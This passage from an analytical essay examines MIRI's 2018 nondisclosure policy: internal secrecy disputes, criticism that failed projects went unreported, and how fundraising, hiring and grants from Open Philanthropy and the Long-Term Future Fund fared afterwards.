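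In a comment on Hubinger's announcement, a MIRI staff member wrote that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without much bureaucracy. They said the policy existed "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". A private default would most help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, because it removed the pressure to decide too early. The staff member worried that many people in machine learning, where publishing advances careers, would conclude that their work was obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it.

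This policy is more moderate than the description of the closed rooms might suggest. Projects that nobody is worried about can stay open, but one doubtful team member is enough to make the nondisclosure default apply. The policy also resembles a suggestion by a user called rk under Bensinger's post that people could be cautious about fundamental insights into intelligence, which might hasten AGI, and share work that could only help align systems like those already in use.

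Hubinger kept publishing. MIRI (2019) introduced him to donors as a co-author of the learned optimization paper, and MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) featured his *Exploring Safe Exploration*, which clarified distinctions he had drawn in an earlier post.

Another researcher funded by MIRI said that the policy had no direct effect on them, since they had always used their own judgement and made most of their work public. They didn't pursue lines of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. This was a deliberate form of the avoidance that Soares hoped to end, and the researcher did not seem to regard it as a problem.

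One reader of Hubinger's announcement described a drawback of secrecy that exceptions like his would avoid. Someone who accepts "one wrong secret" may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, for fear of revealing it, and may be unable to give the true reasons for their beliefs.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) gives a much harsher account. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation closely linked to MIRI.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before the 2018 announcement, but her account covers the period when MIRI was beginning its private projects.

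She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened. Many researchers worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about this would bring it sooner.

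If this is accurate, it weakens the argument that nondisclosure helps researchers think freely. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas inside MIRI before worrying about the danger, and a rule against asking colleagues about their work would hinder that. The reaction to her proposed blog post also suggests that taking dangerous ideas so seriously could make people more inhibited.

A former colleague who had been at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor agreed that it had become secretive "to some extent" about things that might be relevant to AGI, but thought the race between DeepMind and OpenAI was a bigger reason than timelines. The colleague did not remember ever being forbidden to know what someone else was working on, at least in general terms, but said this memory might be wrong. Soares said this more or less matched his own recollection. He thought Taylor was truthfully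 reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations.

Other commenters argued about whether such a rule could ever make sense. One thought secrecy within MIRI seemed "nuts", because the people there already understood the danger and needed to talk to each other to be productive. Another replied that military and intelligence organisations restrict information to those who need it even when they trust their staff, because everyone has a small chance of making a mistake. The chance of a leak does rise with the number of people who know a secret. If each person has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the overall chance is about 10% with five people and 33% with twenty.

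Taylor answered that the rule against asking concealed only who was working on a secret project, from which an outsider would learn almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it. This is a good objection to the rule as she described it. She also inferred that the rule must have served some other purpose, such as keeping people isolated and under control. That doesn't follow, because an organisation new to secrecy could easily adopt a clumsy rule out of caution.

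Taylor linked the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR to a severe mental health crisis she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed this and blamed the influence of someone outside both organisations. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). The dispute concerns much more than the disclosure policy, so it can't show how much harm secrecy alone did.

### Failures that outsiders could not study

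After MIRI reported that its main project had failed, one critic raised a new objection to the policy. The critic found the secrecy understandable but pointed out that, in some areas of research, outsiders didn't know what MIRI had tried, whether it had worked, or why. MIRI had written about its general strategic mistakes, but the critic knew of no detailed post-mortems of its technical approaches. Other researchers therefore had to take MIRI's conclusions on trust or risk repeating its errors. Some might also keep an unusual idea to themselves because they assumed MIRI had already tried it and failed.

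Soares had anticipated that people might independently rediscover MIRI's successes, but his list of costs did not mention that they might also repeat its failures. Repeating failures could be more wasteful, because most attempts in such speculative research will probably fail.

MIRI had some reason to keep even a failed project private, since staff who still had some hope in the theory could reasonably worry that others would use it to make AI more powerful. But MIRI could have described which assumptions broke down, or which problems took longest, without publishing the theory itself. Some of its silence also had other causes. A MIRI employee later said that people overestimated how much it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it had not published an exhaustive list of its outputs.

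## Fundraising, hiring and how donors judged research they could not read

MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to make fundraising harder. It opened its annual fundraiser on 26 November 2018, four days after announcing the policy. Income and headcount are among the few parts of the strategy that outsiders could measure, but neither is a measure of the research's quality.

### Two fundraisers

MIRI tried to raise enough each year to pay for the next. By 25 November 2018 it had raised about $4.3 million, and it expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, excluding one-off costs such as moving offices (MIRI 2018). Its main target was therefore to raise another $500,000. Fast hiring could raise spending to $5.5 million, so MIRI also set a higher target of $1.2 million. It already had about a year and a half of reserves and could have survived missing both targets.

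MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* reported a final total of $951,817 from 348 donors. About 37% of this was matching money, which companies and wealthy sponsors add when other people give. Professional poker players and other sponsors matched $229,000. Facebook matched another $40,072 from eleven supporters who donated before its $7 million pool ran out in the sixteenth second.

The total was far below the previous December's $2.5 million, but the drop is weak evidence about the policy. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the money, compared with 66% the year before.

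Figures for the whole year are even less useful as a test, because more than four-fifths of the money had come in by 25 November. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency donations fell by $1.2 million, more than total income did, so other giving must have risen. The number of donors fell by 16% to 637, mainly because MIRI attracted 27% fewer new ones. One anonymous ether investor in Canada gave $1.02 million, which was a fifth of the year's income and the largest single gift MIRI had ever received from an individual.

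The December 2019 fundraiser is a better test, since donors had had a year to get used to the policy. MIRI aimed to raise $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported $601,120 from at least 259 donors and listed eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including nondisclosure, though MIRI did not know how much each reason had mattered. Several donors had told Colm Ó Riain, who ran MIRI's fundraising, that they disagreed with the policy, or that they could no longer compare MIRI with other charities because it published so little.

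The policy cost MIRI some donations, but other donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better ether price. US tax law had also changed, some supporters who used to earn money to donate had gone to work on the problems directly, and MIRI's bigger budget may have made an extra dollar look less useful. MIRI had also encouraged people to give early, which may have brought some 2019 donations forward to 2017 and 2018. Its fundraisers usually depended on one to four large donors, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.

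Matching money accounts for most of the fall from 2018, when MIRI could draw on three matching campaigns, compared with only one in 2019. Excluding matching money, donors gave about $600,000 in the 2018 fundraiser. In 2019 Facebook matched $45,915 and some employers also matched their staff's gifts, so donors themselves gave at most $555,000. By this estimate, their giving fell by 7% or a little more. The estimate is rough, because people also give more when matching is generous, but it isn't evidence that small donors left MIRI in large numbers over secrecy.

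### Hiring and spending

In December 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring around ten new research staff by the end of 2019. It wanted people who "natively think in math or code" and would take seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment. It looked for them mainly through a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and paid all the participants' expenses. Programmers spent a few days discussing AI risk, learning CFAR-style reasoning techniques, and hearing about research at MIRI and elsewhere.

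MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. One participant joined the staff that year, four became interns, and about ten more seemed likely to join within a year. Several went to work for other safety organisations. MIRI also hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months, at a cost of about $170,000. It found that offering higher pay helped it attract engineers.

Interest in MIRI was high before the announcement. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on its 2018 summer fellows programme with CFAR, up from 50 applicants for 20 places a year earlier.

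Hiring started slowly. MIRI added three researchers in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer. It lowered its forecast to six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI (2019) reported eight that December, with a ninth due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. The newest recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Seraphina Nix, who was about to finish a mathematics degree.

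MIRI thus came close to its goal and hired more people in the year after the announcement than in the year before. The policy evidently didn't stop capable people from joining. It may still have put some off, since MIRI was also recruiting from a much larger pool and paying more, which could have hidden the effect. The workshops probably helped too, because candidates, unlike donors, could spend several days with MIRI's staff instead of judging it by its papers.

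All this was expensive. The table compares MIRI's own forecasts with what it spent.

| Year | Forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million, without one-off costs | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | Slightly over $7.4 million (December estimate) |

Part of the 2018 overrun was deliberate. MIRI had more money than it had planned for, so it spent more on workshops and interns and raised the pay of staff who had been earning well below market rates. Securing and renovating a new office in Berkeley took about another $300,000. The landlord of the best office available wanted a tenant from 1 November, two months before MIRI could move in. In 2020 the extra cost came largely from relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

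By then MIRI was spending three and a half times as much as in 2017. It had planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Instead, in December 2020, it announced that its main project had largely failed and that some staff were leaving because MIRI was moving away from work they were particularly suited for. The hiring drive had almost reached its target, but it had partly recruited for a project that MIRI then stopped prioritising.

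### A regular donor stops giving

One long-standing MIRI donor, who worked in finance, published a review of AI safety organisations every December. The donor compared each organisation's research that year with its budget, much as a securities analyst would assess companies. The 2018 review appeared a few weeks after MIRI announced its policy, and the method no longer worked for MIRI. By the donor's count, MIRI had published almost nothing that year apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*. This was harsh, given the dozens of smaller posts on MIRI's own list, but most of the new work was not public.

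The reviewer thought donors faced a dilemma. Refusing to fund secret research would put pressure on researchers to publish dangerous ideas for money, but funding it on trust would invite abuse, because anyone can claim to be doing important work that has to stay secret. An organisation might also keep quiet because it has nothing worth publishing, its staff enjoy feeling that they have exciting secrets, or it is doing something wrong. The reviewer did not accuse MIRI of any of these, and described it as just the sort of organisation that might really need extreme secrecy.

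The reviewer considered three possible solutions. One was for people of impeccable moral character to do the secret work. Donors would have to understand these people's principles and trust them to act on those principles whatever the consequences. The reviewer did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met this standard.

Another idea was for major donors to read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. The reviewer joked that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping that secret too, which was perhaps a reassuring sign that it could keep secrets. This is the most practical of the three ideas. Companies routinely show confidential information to large investors who have promised not to pass it on, and one competent reader could have told small donors a good deal without revealing technical details. It would have meant trusting another person with the research, a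 drawback that MIRI took seriously.

The last idea was to rely on staff to leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas. This might catch fraud, but it wouldn't help with the more likely problem, that honest people were working hard on something that would fail. Even Jessica Taylor, for all her criticism of MIRI, couldn't have told donors whether the secret projects were promising.

None of this satisfied the reviewer, who had given to MIRI for many years and described its past work as groundbreaking. The review ended with its donation decisions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. The reviewer wrote that they could not give to MIRI "in good faith" that year because of its lack of disclosure, and that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than almost any comparable group. They gave instead to CHAI and to the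 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group with a much smaller budget.

The reviewer repeated the decision in 2019, adding that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams spending years on pointless work. The reviewer also gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress had been slower than expected, because they thought organisations' reports on themselves differed mainly in how optimistic or pushy the organisations were, and revealed little about how well the research was going.

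A MIRI supporter replied on LessWrong that the risk of abuse was not a serious worry in this case. The supporter had never understood most of MIRI's technical papers but endorsed donating anyway, because MIRI's leaders had reasoned well about AI risk in public. On this view, the new policy removed little of the evidence that mattered. The supporter also teased the reviewer for worrying both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research.

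A donor who can't tell whether the research is good has reason to object either way, since the money is wasted if the research is bad and other researchers can't use it if it is good. Trusting Soares and Yudkowsky for their general reasoning also has limits, because they could be right about the danger of AI and still be wrong about whether they could build an alternative to gradient descent.

The supporter's argument about MIRI's progress reports was stronger. A somewhat negative report was less worrying than a claim that everything was going well, because MIRI had little incentive to invent bad news. Within a year this looked right, since the disappointment Soares expressed in December 2019 was the clearest warning donors received that the main project might fail. The supporter had also imagined five years of silence and then being "unpleasantly blindsided" by news that MIRI had long considered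 the work doomed, and wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results along the way.

A researcher funded by MIRI agreed that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but did not see why having some private output should disqualify it. They compared secret research to a charity's management overheads. Donors would prefer less of their money to go on something with no immediate, visible benefit, but a charity with high overheads can still be the best one to support.

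The comparison works as long as the public research is good enough to justify the whole budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of MIRI's $6 million in 2019 went to public research. A donor who counted the private work as worthless would be paying $3 for every $1 of research they could see. That might be a bargain if the public research included another result like logical induction. But by MIRI's own scores, its public results in 2018 were modest, and donors couldn't see the programming projects it was spending heavily to staff. So a donor had to place at least some value on private work they couldn't read.

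### Why the large funders continued

Institutional funders knew about the policy and gave more than before. In February 2019, three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a new two-year grant, which totaled $2,652,500 after an addition that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). In April 2020 MIRI announced its largest grant to date, $7,703,750 over two years (MIRI, 2020). With the rest of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

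Open Philanthropy explained both grants briefly, writing that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* was its fullest recent statement of these. That write-up relied heavily on the outside review of logical induction and set the aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. The case for supporting MIRI's largely private research in 2020 therefore still rested partly on a paper MIRI had published in 2016. Neither of the write-ups for the two later grants discussed the nondisclosure policy.

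A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers decided the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read and discussed material that the organisations had submitted, then each proposed how much of a fixed budget every organisation should get. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If five members had proposed $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $10 million for a charity, it would have received $4 million, although three of the five had proposed less. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over a majority vote or consensus to leave room for individual judgement, including strong enthusiasm that others didn't share.

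Open Philanthropy did not say whether the committee had seen any of MIRI's private research, so it is unclear whether this was the arrangement the reviewer had hoped for, in which a large donor checks the work on behalf of small ones. It warned other donors against reading too much into its grants and admitted that it wasn't providing as much vetting and oversight as it would like. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were, a mistake that a small donor would have been making by giving to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had done so.

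The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and lets a small group of managers distribute them, gave MIRI $40,000 on 30 November 2018, eight days after the announcement. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) explains that the managers had rushed that round to finish before the year-end giving season, so the grant is weak evidence of what they thought of the policy.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI another $100,000 in April 2020. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner, one of its managers, called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate". Much of its public work didn't fit into an existing discipline and was valuable only if certain guesses about the future of AI were correct, and much of its other work was private. She still thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work, and pointed to the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance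 of one of its decision theory papers by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal.

These are sensible things to look at when the work is hidden, and Toner was more open about the difficulty than Open Philanthropy had been. But they are evidence about the people, and only indirectly about the projects. The philosophy paper came from MIRI's older line of mathematical research. Good hires show that MIRI could persuade talented people to join, and some of them presumably learned more about the research than donors could. However, people are unlikely to join unless they are already optimistic.

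Large funders could afford to take this kind of risk. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based", meaning that it accepted many failures in return for a few very large successes, and its grant to MIRI was one of many. The failure of MIRI's main project eight months after the 2020 grant therefore doesn't show that the grant was a mistake. The money was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever it tried next.

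MIRI became much more dependent on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 27% of its income in 2018. By December 2020, Open Philanthropy had provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI reported receiving that year, or more than two-thirds. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000 in 2020, half the predicted amount. MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter and told supporters that it would make its case to them once its plans were more solid.
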